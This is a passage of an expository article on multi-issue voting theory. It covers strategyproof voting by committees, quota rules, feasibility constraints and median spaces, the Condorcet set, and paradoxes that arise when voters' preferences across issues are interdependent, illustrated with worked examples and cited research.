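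This seems to contradict the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. The theorem applies when there are at least three possible outcomes, and two issues with two options each already give four. It says that if voters may rank the outcomes in any order without ties, any strategyproof rule that can produce every outcome is a dictatorship.

However, the theorem applies only to rules that must work for every possible ranking, including interdependent ones. Shimomura, in *Partially efficient voting by committees*, explains that separability reduces the problem to one choice between two alternatives for each issue. The theorem does not cover such choices, and many strategyproof rules exist for them.

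### Voting by committees

A rule for a single yes-or-no issue can be described by listing its *winning coalitions*, the groups of voters whose support is enough to pass it. Any group that contains a winning coalition must also be on the list. *Voting by committees*, which Barberà and colleagues (1991) introduced, gives each issue its own list, called a "committee", and passes the issue if its supporters form a winning coalition.

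Under majority voting, the winning coalitions are the groups of more than half the voters. A *quota* rule passes an issue if it has at least $q$ supporters. Weighted voting passes an issue if its supporters' weights add up to at least some threshold. A voter has a veto on an issue if she belongs to every winning coalition. In a four-voter example from *Comparing Voting by Committees According to Their Manipulability* (Arribillaga and Massó, 2017), an issue passes if voter 2 supports it together with voter 1 or voter 3, so voter 2 has a veto and voter 4 has no influence on that issue.

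Quotas can differ between issues. Suppose five doctors share a practice. Holding a training day needs two votes, hiring a nurse needs three, and opening on Saturdays needs all five, because everyone would have to work.

| Doctor | Training day (quota 2) | Nurse (quota 3) | Saturdays (quota 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | no | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | yes | yes |
| Carla | no | yes | yes |
| Dev | yes | no | yes |
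| Eve | no | no | no |
| Supporters | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Result | passes | passes | fails |

The result is 110, whereas majority voting would have given 011. Ana gets the outcome she wants only on the nurse, but no other ballot would help her, because the training day passes and Saturday opening fails however she votes, and the practice would not hire the nurse without her support.

### The theorem and its proof

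Suppose every bundle is feasible and voters may have any issue-separable ranking without ties. Barberà and colleagues proved that a rule is strategyproof and can produce every bundle if and only if it is voting by committees, where each issue's list of winning coalitions contains at least one coalition and excludes the empty one. If the rule must also treat all voters alike, only quota rules remain, as *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) notes. The five doctors could choose among $5^3 = 125$ quota rules for their three issues.

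The argument that majority voting is strategyproof also works for voting by committees. Every group that contains a winning coalition also wins, so a voter's support can help an issue pass but never make it fail.

The other direction is harder. The first step is to show that if everyone has the same favourite bundle, the rule must choose it. Since the rule can produce every bundle, some set of ballots produces this one. We can replace those ballots one at a time with rankings that put the bundle first. The result must stay the same each time, because if a replacement changed it, that voter would gain by going back to her old ballot.

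A voter's *menu* is the set of bundles she can obtain by varying her own ballot while the other voters' ballots stay the same. Under a strategyproof rule, she always gets her favourite bundle on the menu. The proof shows that each issue on a menu must be either fixed or free for her to decide, regardless of how the other issues are settled.

Two voters, Rosa and Tom, are voting on two issues. Rosa ranks the outcomes 00 ≻ 01 ≻ 10 ≻ 11. Tom's menu contains 00, because 00 wins if he also ranks it first. There are two kinds of menu to rule out.

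- **The menu contains 11 but lacks 10 or 01.** Say it lacks 10, and Tom's ranking is 10 ≻ 11 ≻ 00 ≻ 01. He gets 11. Rosa could submit a ballot with 10 first, and since they would then agree, the result would be 10, which she prefers. The same argument works if 01 is missing.
- **The menu contains 10 and 01 but lacks 11.** Suppose Tom wants both issues to pass. He gets 10 if he cares more about the first issue and 01 if he cares more about the second. Now change Rosa's favourite to 01. If Tom cares more about the second issue, the result must be 01, because Rosa's old ballot would have produced it. If he cares more about the first, the result cannot be 00 or 01, or Rosa would have gained by submitting the new ballot when her old ranking was the true one. It cannot be 10 either, because that is now her last choice and she could get 11 by putting it first. The result must therefore be 11. But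 then Tom, when he cares more about the second issue and gets 01, would gain by pretending to care more about the first.

From any remaining menu, Tom gets the outcome he prefers on every free issue. The result therefore depends only on his favourite bundle, and what he says about one issue has no effect on the other. The argument is longer with more voters and issues, but the conclusion is the same. The rule must be voting by committees, in which whether an issue passes depends only on who supports it, and extra support can never make it fail, because the extra supporter would then gain by pretending to oppose it.

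### Why rules that share out victories invite false votes

The theorem rules out any strategyproof method that compensates people who lose on one issue by giving them more influence on another. Suppose four people vote on two issues in turn, and a person's vote counts for half on the second issue if she got her way on the first. All four want the first issue to pass. On the second, two are in favour and two against, and a tie means it fails.

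If everyone votes honestly, each of the four votes on the second issue counts for half, and the issue fails on a 1 to 1 tie. A supporter of the second issue can get it passed by falsely opposing the first. The first issue still passes by three votes to one, but her vote on the second now counts in full, so the second passes by 1.5 to 1.

Lackner, Maly and Nardi (2023), in *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions*, call this free-riding. They studied two large families of rules, many of which aim to spread satisfaction among voters, and found that free-riding can benefit a voter under every rule except the one that picks the most popular option on each issue. They also found that free-riding is risky when a rule decides the issues in sequence, because a false vote can leave the voter worse off on later issues, and she would need to know everyone's preferences to be sure that it won't. In their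 simulations the risk was significant, although free-riding helped more often than it hurt. An organiser might reasonably accept some free-riding in return for a fairer result, but could not promise voters that an honest vote is always best.

### What strategyproofness costs in efficiency

Barberà and colleagues showed that, with three or more issues, dictatorship is the only rule that is both strategyproof and Pareto-efficient for voters with separable preferences. Benoît and Kornhauser's theorem in the last section assumed that the rule decides each issue separately, but here that follows from strategyproofness.

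Shimomura asked how much efficiency a strategyproof rule could still guarantee if voters' preferences were similar enough. His conditions form a ladder. At step $T$, the result must not be Pareto-dominated if some bundle is among every voter's top $T$ choices. Step 1 only requires the rule to choose a bundle that everyone ranks first, and the last step is full Pareto efficiency. For strategyproof rules, he proved that the ladder reduces to three conditions:

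| Some bundle is among everyone's top | Strategyproof rules whose result is then never Pareto-dominated |
|---|---|
| 1 | All voting by committees |
| 2 or 3 | Only voting by "stable committee" |
| 4 or more | Only dictatorship, if there are at least three issues |

The three-voter example in the last section shows why majority voting fails at the fourth step. All three voters rank 111 fourth and prefer it to the result, 000.

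A rule uses a *stable committee* if every issue has the same winning coalitions and, whenever the voters split into two camps, exactly one camp is a winning coalition. The doctors' rule breaks the first requirement. Suppose two of them want both the training day and the nurse, the other three want neither, and nobody wants to open on Saturdays. Two votes are enough to pass the training day but not the nurse. If all five prefer the nurse alone to the training day alone, the result is Pareto-dominated by the nurse alone, which could be everyone's second choice.

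The second requirement prevents similar failures. Suppose one camp wants only the first issue to pass and the other wants only the second. If both camps are winning coalitions, both issues pass, even though everyone might prefer that neither did. If neither camp is a winning coalition, both issues fail, even though everyone might prefer that both passed.

Few rules meet these requirements. With three voters there are 18 possible lists of winning coalitions for one issue, so there are $18^3 = 5{,}832$ ways to vote by committees on three issues. Only four of these, the three dictatorships and majority voting, use a stable committee. For any odd number of voters, majority voting is the only stable rule that treats everyone alike. With an even number, no such rule exists, because the voters can split into two equal groups. A four-member board can solve this by giving its chair two votes, since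 one side then always has at least three of the five votes. This gives the chair more power than the other members but no veto.

### Issues with more than two options

Le Breton and Sen extended the result to issues with any number of options. If voters' preferences are separable and sufficiently varied, a strategyproof rule must still decide each issue separately. But the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies within any issue that has three or more options, so if voters may rank those options in any order, each such issue must have a dictator. Different issues can have different dictators.

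The usual solution is to restrict preferences within each issue. When the options have a natural order, such as the size of a budget, voters may have *single-peaked* preferences, meaning that each has a favourite level and likes other levels less the further they are from it in either direction. *Generalized median voter schemes and committees* (Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti, 1993) studies strategyproof rules for such voters. Each rule works like a series of yes-or-no votes on whether to spend at least a certain amount, with a requirement for passing that never gets easier to meet as the amount rises.

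Suppose five people's favourite budgets for a park are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 3 million dollars. Spending at least 1 million needs two supporters, at least 2 million needs three, and at least 3 million needs four. These levels have four, three and two supporters, so the budget is 2 million. The two people who want 3 million cannot raise it by exaggerating, because their ballots already count in favour of every level. If each level needed three supporters, the rule would choose the median favourite, which is also 2 million here.

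### When a voter's preferences are interdependent

The stadium voter from the first section ranks the bundles 11 ≻ 10 ≻ 00 ≻ 01, where the first digit stands for the team and the second for the stadium. Suppose two others vote with her under majority rule, one for the stadium alone and one for neither. If she votes honestly for both, the team fails and the stadium passes, which is her worst outcome. If she votes against the stadium, neither passes, which she prefers. Her best ballot therefore depends on how she expects the others to vote.

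Such preferences are plausible where people use these rules. Arribillaga and Massó describe a department that votes on which job candidates to hire. A professor might rate two candidates in the same field above everyone else but, for the sake of diversity, prefer hiring one of them and someone from another field to hiring both.

If every quota is above 1 and below the number of voters $n$, any voter with a nonseparable ranking can sometimes gain by voting dishonestly. Quotas of 1 and $n$ give some protection. If the team needs only one vote, the stadium voter can guarantee the team by voting yes on it, so she can safely vote for the stadium too. Barberà, Massó and Neme (1999), in *Maximal Domains of Preferences Preserving Strategy-Proofness for Generalized Median Voter Schemes*, found that for issues with ordered options, the range of preferences for which honesty is safe also depends on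 how the rule distributes power.

Arribillaga and Massó call one rule more manipulable than another if voters can gain from dishonesty at every ranking where they can under the other rule, and at some others too. They show that, with at least three voters, replacing an intermediate quota with 1 or $n$ on any issue makes a quota rule less manipulable. The least manipulable quota rules use 1 or $n$ on every issue. Quota rules with only intermediate quotas are all equally manipulable, and more so than any other quota rule.

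For two issues, their criterion gives the following counts out of the 24 possible rankings.

| Quotas | Rankings at which a voter can sometimes gain |
|---|---|
| Both between 1 and $n$ | 16 |
| One between, the other equal to 1 or $n$ | 14 |
| Both equal to 1 or $n$ | 10 |

The 16 rankings in the first row are the full set of nonseparable rankings. The comparison does not measure how often a voter has a chance to gain by voting dishonestly, so two rules can be equally manipulable in this sense even if a voter is far more likely to be pivotal under one of them.

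It also does not account for how easily a voter can spot a chance to manipulate. *Obvious manipulations of tops-only voting rules* (2022) studies false ballots that improve a voter's best or worst possible result, which she can identify without knowing how others vote. By this standard, extreme quotas do worse than intermediate ones. The earlier voter supports both longer prison sentences and new prisons but dreads longer sentences alone, with the ranking 11 ≻ 00 ≻ 01 ≻ 10. If longer sentences need a unanimous vote and new prisons need a majority, an honest ballot leaves her worst outcome possible, and she can rule it out by voting against longer sentences. When both quotas are intermediate, every bundle remains possible however she votes, so no ballot improves her best or worst case.

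A group may be able to pass or block an issue by itself even when no individual can. With $n$ voters and a quota of $q$, a group of $c$ voters can do neither if $c$ is less than $q$ and no more than $n - q$. With five voters and a majority quota of three, no pair can pass or block an issue. A pair can pass an issue if the quota is two and block one if it is four, though no individual can do either under those quotas. According to *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026), no nondictatorial voting-by-committees rule is immune to obvious manipulation by groups of half the voters or more. Majority voting with an odd number of voters comes as close to that limit as possible.

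### Which quotas to choose

For most votes, these results favour deciding every issue by simple majority, with an odd number of voters or a casting vote for the chair. This rule is strategyproof for voters with separable preferences, satisfies Shimomura's intermediate efficiency condition and gives voters with interdependent preferences no obvious way to gain from a false vote.

An organiser may still have good reasons to require two-thirds for some measure, such as protecting existing arrangements. But a two-thirds quota is exactly as manipulable as a simple majority on Arribillaga and Massó's criterion, so discouraging strategic voting is not a reason to choose it. Mixing quotas on one ballot can also produce a result that every voter likes less than some other possible result.

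Quotas of 1 and $n$ make sense mainly in small groups, for measures that one member should be free to adopt or refuse. In a public referendum, they would let a single voter pass or block a law. With two issues, even these quotas would leave 10 of the 24 rankings open to manipulation, so an organiser who finds widespread interdependence cannot remove the problem by adjusting the quotas.

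## Decisions in which some combinations are impossible

The guarantees so far assume that officials can carry out whichever bundle wins. When they cannot, issue-by-issue majority voting can fail even if every voter has additive preferences.

The *feasible set* consists of the bundles that officials can carry out. A bundle can be infeasible for several reasons. A budget may cover only some of the projects on the ballot. A council may have exactly five seats for nine candidates. Two measures may set different rates for the same tax. One measure may depend on another, as when a ballot asks whether to build a tram line and whether to extend it to the airport. Answers can also contradict each other, as they could in the vote on the old bridge in the first section.

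### Three popular projects and money for two

A town is considering a playground, a footbridge and a clinic, in that order. Each costs $1 million, and the town has $2 million. Three voters have additive preferences with these scores:

| Voter | Playground | Footbridge | Clinic | Total for 110 | Total for 101 | Total for 011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
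| 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 6 |

With $3 million, the town would build all three projects, which is everyone's favourite bundle. With $2 million, there is no Condorcet winner, because 110 beats 101, 101 beats 011, and 011 beats 110. Even if people vote only for bundles the town can afford, the ballots are 110, 011 and 101, so each project passes by two votes to one and the town is still $1 million short.

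The shortage forces voter 1 to choose between projects. She wants the clinic if the money would otherwise go unspent, but not if it would otherwise pay for the footbridge. Whether she wants the clinic therefore depends on what else passes, even though the clinic is always worth one point to her.

To tell a constraint apart from interdependent preferences, an organiser can ask voters to imagine that the constraint is gone. If a donor offered to pay for the third project, for example, Voter 1 would want the clinic as well as the other two. Someone who wants the footbridge only to reach the hospital across the river might not want both the footbridge and the clinic even if they were free, which would make her preferences interdependent.

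A second test uses only bundles the town can afford, so the budget cannot explain a reversal in a voter's preference. For example, a voter might prefer the playground to the footbridge if the clinic fails (100 over 010) but the footbridge to the playground if the clinic passes (011 over 101).

The voter in the first section who feared for her state's credit rating had interdependent preferences, since the state could issue both bonds but she disliked that outcome. A legal debt limit that allowed only one bond would be a constraint, and it would apply to every voter.

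### Which strategyproof rules survive

Barberà and colleagues (2005) worked out which rules remain strategyproof when some bundles are infeasible. Each voter votes for her favourite feasible bundle. A strategyproof rule must still be voting by committees, but the committees for different issues can no longer be chosen independently.

How they fit depends on the shape of the feasible set. The first step is to divide the issues into the smallest possible blocks such that what is possible inside a block never depends on what happens outside it. There is only one way to do this. If voters can have any additive preferences, and the rule can produce every feasible bundle, the number of possible outcomes in each block determines which rules are strategyproof:

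- With one outcome, there is nothing to decide.
- With two outcomes, any committee works if it always selects exactly one of them.
- With three or more outcomes, one voter must decide the whole block, though different blocks can have different dictators.

The last case follows from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. In any such block, Barberà and colleagues find three outcomes that additive voters can rank in any order, and the theorem then implies that one voter is a dictator.

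Suppose three friends are sharing a dessert. The kitchen will add either syrup or milk but not both, and ice cream is optional. With the issues in the order syrup, milk, ice cream, the feasible bundles are 101, 011, 100 and 010. Syrup and milk form one block with two outcomes, and ice cream forms another. If the friends have additive preferences, they can safely decide each block by majority.

Barberà and colleagues' condition for a block with two outcomes prevents both from winning at once, but the organiser must also make sure that one of them always wins. If syrup and milk each needed all three votes, a split vote would select neither, and the kitchen could not make the dessert.

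Now suppose one of the friends is the dessert voter from the second section, who is issue-separable but not additive. She ranks the feasible bundles

$$101 \succ 011 \succ 010 \succ 100,$$

so she prefers syrup with ice cream and milk without it. One friend votes for syrup alone and the other for milk alone. If she votes honestly for 101, syrup wins, ice cream loses, and she gets 100, her last choice. If she votes for milk instead, she gets 010.

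Without the constraint, she could safely vote yes on both syrup and milk, because she always wants each of them. With it, she must choose between them, and her choice depends on the ice cream. An additive voter only compares her scores for syrup and milk, which don't depend on the ice cream. This is why, under the constraint, more rules can be strategyproof for additive voters than for issue-separable voters. Majority voting on the two blocks is also safe for voters who are fully separable but not additive, because for them syrup and milk together are a separable set.

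If voters' preferences are separable across issues, a rule with three or more possible results must be a dictatorship unless each issue is either fixed in advance or completely free.

A budget can give even voters with additive preferences a reason to vote strategically. The town's three projects form a single block with seven affordable outcomes, so only a dictatorship is strategyproof. Two projects with money for only one still leave three outcomes, because the town can also build neither. Suppose one voter wants both projects but prefers the playground, while a second votes for the footbridge and a third votes to build nothing. If the first voter votes for the playground, no option gets a majority and the town builds nothing. She does better by voting for the footbridge, which then wins.

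The town can avoid this by committing to spend the money. That leaves only two outcomes, so majority voting is safe. With three projects, it could set the clinic aside and let people vote freely on the other two, which is safe even for issue-separable voters. Both solutions rule out affordable bundles that voters might have preferred.

The difficulty remains even when projects can be partly funded. In *The Structure of Strategy-Proof Social Choice Part I*, Nehring and Puppe consider voters who divide a fixed budget among public goods, with additive preferences and diminishing returns from each good. With two goods, the possible divisions lie along a line, and choosing the median of the voters' favourite divisions is strategyproof. With three or more goods, only dictatorships are strategyproof.

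### When majorities contradict each other

The same problem arises when the issues are logically linked. Suppose three council members vote 111, 100 and 010 on the three questions about the old bridge. Each member's votes are consistent, but majorities hold that the bridge is unsafe, that the city must close unsafe bridges, and that it need not close this one.

This vote has the same structure as the vote on the three projects. If the town's third question were "Should we leave out the clinic?", the only impossible bundle would be 110, as it is for the bridge, and the town's three ballots would match the council's.

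Nehring and Puppe show that, with an odd number of voters, issue-by-issue majority voting always gives a feasible result if and only if every minimal impossible combination of answers involves just two issues. An impossible combination is minimal if dropping any one of its answers makes it possible.

If every voter casts a feasible ballot, majority voting on two issues cannot select two incompatible answers, because the two majorities would share at least one voter, whose own ballot would then be infeasible. With three or more issues, three voters are enough to produce an infeasible outcome. Each rejects a different one of the incompatible answers and accepts all the others, so every answer in the combination gets at least two of the three votes.

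| Constraint | Smallest impossible combinations | Is the majority result always feasible? |
|---|---|---|
| Two measures conflict | Yes to both | Yes |
| The airport extension requires the tram line | Yes to the extension, no to the line | Yes |
| Money for one of three projects | Yes to any two | Yes |
| Money for two of three projects | Yes to all three | No |
| Exactly one seat for three candidates | Yes to any two; no to all three | No |
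| The old bridge | Yes, yes, no | No |

Feasible sets that meet the condition are called *median spaces*. In a median space, taking the majority answer on each issue from any three feasible bundles gives a feasible bundle, the median of the three. An organiser can therefore test a feasible set by checking every group of three bundles.

Higher quotas can prevent some conflicts outside median spaces. If each of the town's three projects needs more than two-thirds of the vote, all three can pass only if at least one voter votes for all of them, which the ballot does not allow. However, projects with majority support may then fail even though money is left over.

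No set of quotas can guarantee exactly one winner when three candidates compete for one seat. To prevent two candidates from both winning, their quotas must add up to at least 100 percent. Since this holds for every pair, the three quotas must total at least 150 percent. But guaranteeing a winner requires a total of at most 100 percent.

Honest voting can backfire even when the result is feasible. Suppose a voter dislikes the tram line but would accept it to get the airport extension. She scores the line at −2 and the extension at 3, so she ranks the feasible bundles 11 ≻ 00 ≻ 10. If the other two vote 10 and 00, her honest vote for 11 produces 10, her last choice, while a vote for 00 stops the line. In median spaces, majority voting is strategyproof for issue-separable voters whose favourite bundle is feasible, but her favourite, the extension without the line, is impossible.

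Part of the earlier guarantee about Condorcet winners also holds on median spaces. *Condorcet winners on median spaces* (Buechel, 2014) shows that, for a large class of preferences, if a Condorcet winner exists, it must be the median.

### The Condorcet set

In *The Condorcet set*, Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2014) ask which feasible bundles still count as majority decisions when the majorities on different issues conflict. A feasible bundle belongs to the Condorcet set if no other feasible bundle follows the majority on all the same issues and at least one more. Despite the name, the definition uses majorities on single issues, not head-to-head votes between bundles. If the bundle that follows the majority on every issue is feasible, it is the only member; otherwise the set has at least three members.

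The members of the Condorcet set are exactly the results that voting on one issue at a time can produce. In such a vote, the majority decides each issue unless earlier decisions have already forced the answer. With the town's ballots 110, 011 and 101, the first two projects voted on pass and the third fails for lack of money. The Condorcet set is therefore 110, 101 and 011, and whoever sets the order of voting decides which project to drop.

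The set can be large. If seven candidates win majorities for five seats, any five of them form an acceptable council, which gives 21 possibilities. With divisible budgets, the disagreement is easier to contain. Suppose three people want to split $10 million between parks, roads and schools as follows:

| Voter | Parks | Roads | Schools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
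| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Median | 5 | 4 | 3 | 12 |

The medians exceed the budget by $2 million. If spending is set in whole millions, the Condorcet set contains the six ways to cut that amount without giving any service more than its median. Nehring and colleagues show that a small excess over the budget leaves only a limited number of decisions open. But when voters rank alternatives, reversing a single comparison in an otherwise consistent ranking can leave every comparison open.

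### Choosing a repair

An organiser who needs a single result has to choose a member of the Condorcet set. *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules and their properties* (Lang, Pigozzi and colleagues, 2015) compares many ways of making this choice. One of its examples, slightly simplified, could describe a city voting on a pool, an ice rink, a housing estate and a new water main. The city cannot supply the estate together with the pool or the rink unless it builds the main, and it can build the main only if it also builds the estate.

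Of 17 voters, six want everything, four want only the pool and the rink, and seven want only the estate. The pool and the rink each pass 10 to 7, the estate passes 13 to 4, and the main fails 11 to 6, a combination the city cannot carry out.

One way to resolve an impossible combination is to take the decisions in order of majority size, largest first, and skip any that conflicts with those already made. The estate passes and the main fails, so the city must drop the pool and the rink and build only the estate.

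Another repair, the *median rule*, chooses the feasible bundle that agrees with the most individual votes across all issues. The three members of the Condorcet set have these totals:

| Bundle | Agreeing votes on pool, rink, estate and main | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10 + 10 + 13 + 6 | 39 |
| Estate only | 7 + 7 + 13 + 11 | 38 |
| Pool and rink only | 10 + 10 + 4 + 11 | 35 |

The median rule builds everything, and so disagrees with the first repair on three of the four issues.

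The rule that drops the weakest majorities never overturns a unanimous answer, but two districts that each choose the same bundle may choose a different one when they pool their votes. The median rule avoids that inconsistency but can overturn a unanimous answer. Neither rule is strategyproof, because both can produce every feasible bundle and neither is a dictatorship.

The result of the median rule also depends on how officials divide the questions. If the ballot combined the pool and the rink into one leisure centre, building everything would agree with 29 votes and building only the estate with 31. The estate alone would then win, even though nobody's wishes had changed. Dropping the weakest majorities gives the same result on either ballot.

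A third approach is to redefine the issues so that no combination is impossible. The council could vote only on the first two questions about the old bridge and let the third follow from them. It would then have to close the bridge, although two of its three members oppose closing it. Someone must also decide in advance which questions are premises and which is the conclusion. This choice affects the result, because the bridge would stay open if the council voted only on whether to close it.

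The ballot could ask which two of the three projects to build. Every answer would be affordable, but the majority cycle would remain. The question would also have three options, so any strategyproof rule under which each option could win would make one voter a dictator.

Sometimes a better description of the options removes the constraint. Suppose a city has four plans for a park. If it treats each plan as a separate issue and requires exactly one to pass, only a dictatorship is strategyproof. If the plans differ only in whether they include a pond and a café, the city can ask about the pond and the café separately, and all four combinations are feasible. Honest voting on the new ballot is safe only for people with separable preferences on the pond and the café.

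## What goes wrong when preferences are interdependent and people vote sincerely

When preferences are interdependent, sincere issue-by-issue voting can reject a bundle that would beat every other bundle, or pick one that loses to every other. With three or more issues, it can even pick the bundle that every voter ranks last.

In the parking vote from the first section, the price rise and the garage both fail, even though Dave and Mike rank that outcome last. Higher turnout does not necessarily help. *Trouble in Direct Democracy* gives an example in which all 25,461 students at the college vote. If 12,730 share Dave's ranking, 12,730 share Mike's, and Pete is the only one with his, each proposal loses by a single vote and every student except Pete gets their last choice.

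Substitutes can also both pass. In an example from Xia, Lang and Ying's *Sequential voting rules and multiple elections paradoxes*, five people vote on whether to build a swimming pool and a tennis court. Two most want only the pool, two most want only the court, and all four rank getting both last. The fifth wants both. Each project passes by three votes to two, so four of the five get their last choice.

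When an odd number of people vote on two issues, the result is always somebody's favourite, as explained earlier, but with three issues it may be nobody's. Suppose Dave, Mike and Pete share a flat and vote on buying a grill, a foosball table and faster internet, in that order. Each likes all three but thinks they can't afford them all.

| Voter | First | Second | Third | Remaining bundles, in order |
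|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 110 | 101 | 011 | 100, 010, 001, 000, 111 |
| Mike | 011 | 101 | 110 | 100, 010, 001, 000, 111 |
| Pete | 101 | 110 | 011 | 100, 010, 001, 000, 111 |

Each purchase passes by two votes to one, so the result is 111, which all three roommates rank last, below buying nothing. The Condorcet winner is 101, the grill and the internet. The ballots are the same as in the example of the town with three projects and money for two. The town could not carry out all three projects, but the roommates can make all three purchases if a shop gives them credit.

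### Four failures, from mildest to worst

The table assumes an odd number of voters and no ties.

| Failure | Fewest issues | Fewest interdependent voters |
|---|---|---|
| The winning bundle is on nobody's ballot | Three | None |
| A Condorcet winner exists but loses | Two | One |
| The Condorcet loser wins | Two | Two |
| Everyone ranks the result last | Three | More than three-quarters of the electorate, with three issues |

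One voter with interdependent preferences can be enough to defeat a Condorcet winner. In the earlier vote on a pool and a library, both passed although four of the five voters preferred neither to both. Now suppose the fifth voter, who wanted both, ranks the bundles 11 ≻ 00 ≻ 10 ≻ 01, perhaps because she thinks one building alone is not worth the disruption. She still votes yes on both, so both still pass. But 00, which already beat 11, now also beats each single project by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner. The other four voters, two who want only the pool and two who want only the library, all have separable preferences. *Trouble in Direct Democracy* uses the same three rankings with one voter each.

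This works in an electorate of any size if the two separable camps are equally large. But a single interdependent voter can have this effect only when at least one issue is decided by one vote. With wider margins, the separable voters on each winning side would be a majority by themselves, and the result would be the Condorcet winner if there was one.

If only one voter has interdependent preferences, the Condorcet loser cannot win. If the winning bundle is that voter's favourite, then on any issue she and the rest of the majority prefer it to the bundle that differs only on that issue. If it is not her favourite, she voted against it on some issue. Everyone in the majority on that issue therefore has separable preferences and prefers the winning bundle to the one that differs only there. In both cases, the winning bundle beats at least one other bundle, so it is not the Condorcet loser.

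The result can be everyone's last choice only if most voters have interdependent preferences. A separable voter who ranks the result last voted against it on every issue, so all its support came from interdependent voters. Each of them voted against it on at least one issue, because it was not her favourite. With three issues, each interdependent voter can support the result on at most two, so more than three-quarters of the electorate must be interdependent for it to win a majority on all three. With many issues, slightly more than half is enough.

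### A winning bundle that nobody voted for

The mildest failure is an example of what Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998) call the paradox of multiple elections, in their paper of that title. It occurs when the bundle that wins issue by issue gets the fewest votes as a bundle, or ties for the fewest. In an earlier draft, Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker show that three voters are enough, with the same ballots as the roommates. With 13 voters, the winning bundle can be the only one without a vote. For example, if three people vote for each of 110, 101 and 011, and one person votes for each of 100, 010, 001 and 000, every issue passes by seven votes to six and 111 wins.

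With four issues, the result can be the opposite of the most popular bundle. Suppose two people vote for each of 1110, 1101, 1011 and 0111, and three vote for 0000. Each issue passes by six votes to five, so the result is 1111, even though 0000 is the most popular bundle.

The paradox does not prove that anyone's preferences are interdependent. Suppose three voters cast the same ballots as the roommates but have additive preferences, and each scores the two measures she wants at 2 and the third at −1. Each voter then gives 111 a score of 3, below her favourite's 4 but above every other bundle. So 111 is everyone's second choice and the Condorcet winner, whereas for the roommates the same ballots led to the worst possible outcome.

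In 1990, Californians voted on 28 propositions. Eleven won a majority in Los Angeles County, and Brams and colleagues found that none of the roughly 1.8 million ballots cast there matched the county's result on all 28. Of those ballots, 1.72 percent had a no on every proposition, and 0.29 percent followed all of the *Los Angeles Times*'s recommendations.

This is weak evidence of a problem, because a ballot is extremely unlikely to match the outcomes of all 28 propositions anyway. If 60 percent of voters had voted with the winning side on each proposition, and votes on different propositions had been statistically independent, only about one ballot in 1.6 million would have matched all 28 outcomes. Between 7 and 16 percent of voters abstained on each proposition, which made a match even less likely.

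The three environmental propositions from the same election are more informative. The forest and park measures won in the county and the water bonds lost, so the result was 101 (yes, no, yes). Brams and colleagues report that only 99,176 ballots, or 5.9 percent, had that combination. Four other combinations were more popular, and yes on all three got more than four times as many votes. The researchers call the result a dubious compromise.

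It would also take little interdependence to make the result a mistake. By their counts, the water bonds lost by 732,218 votes to 705,030. If all these voters had separable preferences, a majority of them preferred 101 to 111. But suppose 13,595 of the no voters, less than 2 percent of them, would have wanted the bonds once the other two measures had passed, and no yes voter would have changed their mind. A majority would then have preferred 111. These no voters would likely be people who wanted either the whole environmental programme or none of it, and slightly preferred none.

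With two issues, the winning bundle can rank no lower than third out of four by the number of people who voted for exactly that bundle. It ranked third in the US House of Representatives in 1993, when members approved both President Clinton's budget and the North American Free Trade Agreement. Only 18 percent voted for both, while 36 percent voted for only the trade agreement and 32 percent for only the budget. Party divisions can explain this result without interdependent preferences. No Republican voted for the budget, but 75 percent of Republicans voted for the trade agreement, compared with 40 percent of Democrats.

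### How often sincere voting fails

Severe failures also occur outside invented examples. Lacy and Niou documented an internet vote in which nonseparable preferences caused a paradox. In *How Does Separability Affect The Desirability Of Referendum Election Outcomes?*, Hodge and Schwallier (2006) simulated randomly generated elections and found that highly undesirable outcomes do occur, and that interdependent preferences make them significantly more likely.

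The smallest case, with three people voting on two issues, can be calculated exactly. Suppose each separable voter is equally likely to have any of the eight separable rankings, and each interdependent voter is equally likely to have any of the other 16.

| Interdependent voters | A Condorcet winner exists but loses | The Condorcet loser wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| One | 10.9% | 0% |
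| Two | 18.8% | 3.1% |
| Three | 24.6% | 9.4% |

If two voters share a favourite, that bundle wins and is the Condorcet winner, so a failure requires three different favourites. The probability is 3/8 that the ballots look like those in the parking vote, where one voter chooses the winning bundle and each of the others differs from it on a different issue. The winning bundle is then the Condorcet loser if both of the other voters rank it last. Each does so with probability 1/2 if her preferences are interdependent, so when all three voters have interdependent preferences, the Condorcet loser wins with probability 3/8 × 1/4, or 9.4 percent.

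Real voters' preferences are not random, and particular kinds of interdependence can make failures more or less likely. Random electorates often have neither a bundle that no other beats nor a bundle that beats no other. Golenbiewski and colleagues modelled cost-conscious voters, whose preferences are nonseparable in all but the most extreme cases, and proved that an electorate of such voters always has both if every bundle has a different cost.

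Bowman, Hodge and Yu (2014), in *The potential of iterative voting to solve the separability problem*, proposed letting voters revise their ballots as the results come in. *Trouble in Direct Democracy* reports that, in simulations, this often improved on the result of simultaneous voting and very rarely made it worse. So when people vote only once, they often miss a better outcome that they could have reached.

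### Why "sincere" is ambiguous

A voter with separable preferences has only one honest answer to each question on the ballot. But Dave cannot say whether he wants the garage without knowing what happens to the price of a permit. If he votes on each issue for the outcome in his favourite bundle, he answers as if every other issue will go his way.

Xia and colleagues call this voting optimistically. They note that experimental studies support the assumption that people vote this way, but they still consider it arbitrary. Their example is a voter with the ranking

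$$111 \succ 000 \succ 001 \succ 010 \succ 011 \succ 100 \succ 101 \succ 110.$$

A voter may want each of three issues to pass if the other two both pass, and to fail otherwise. She could honestly vote 111 (yes on all three), because it is her favourite bundle, or 000 (no on all three), because she wants each issue to fail in three of the four possible combinations of results on the other two.

A pessimist would compare the worst bundle that could result from each answer and vote for the answer whose worst bundle she prefers. On every issue, one of the two answers could lead to her last-choice bundle, so she votes for the other. The voter above ranks 110 last, so as a pessimist she would vote 001.

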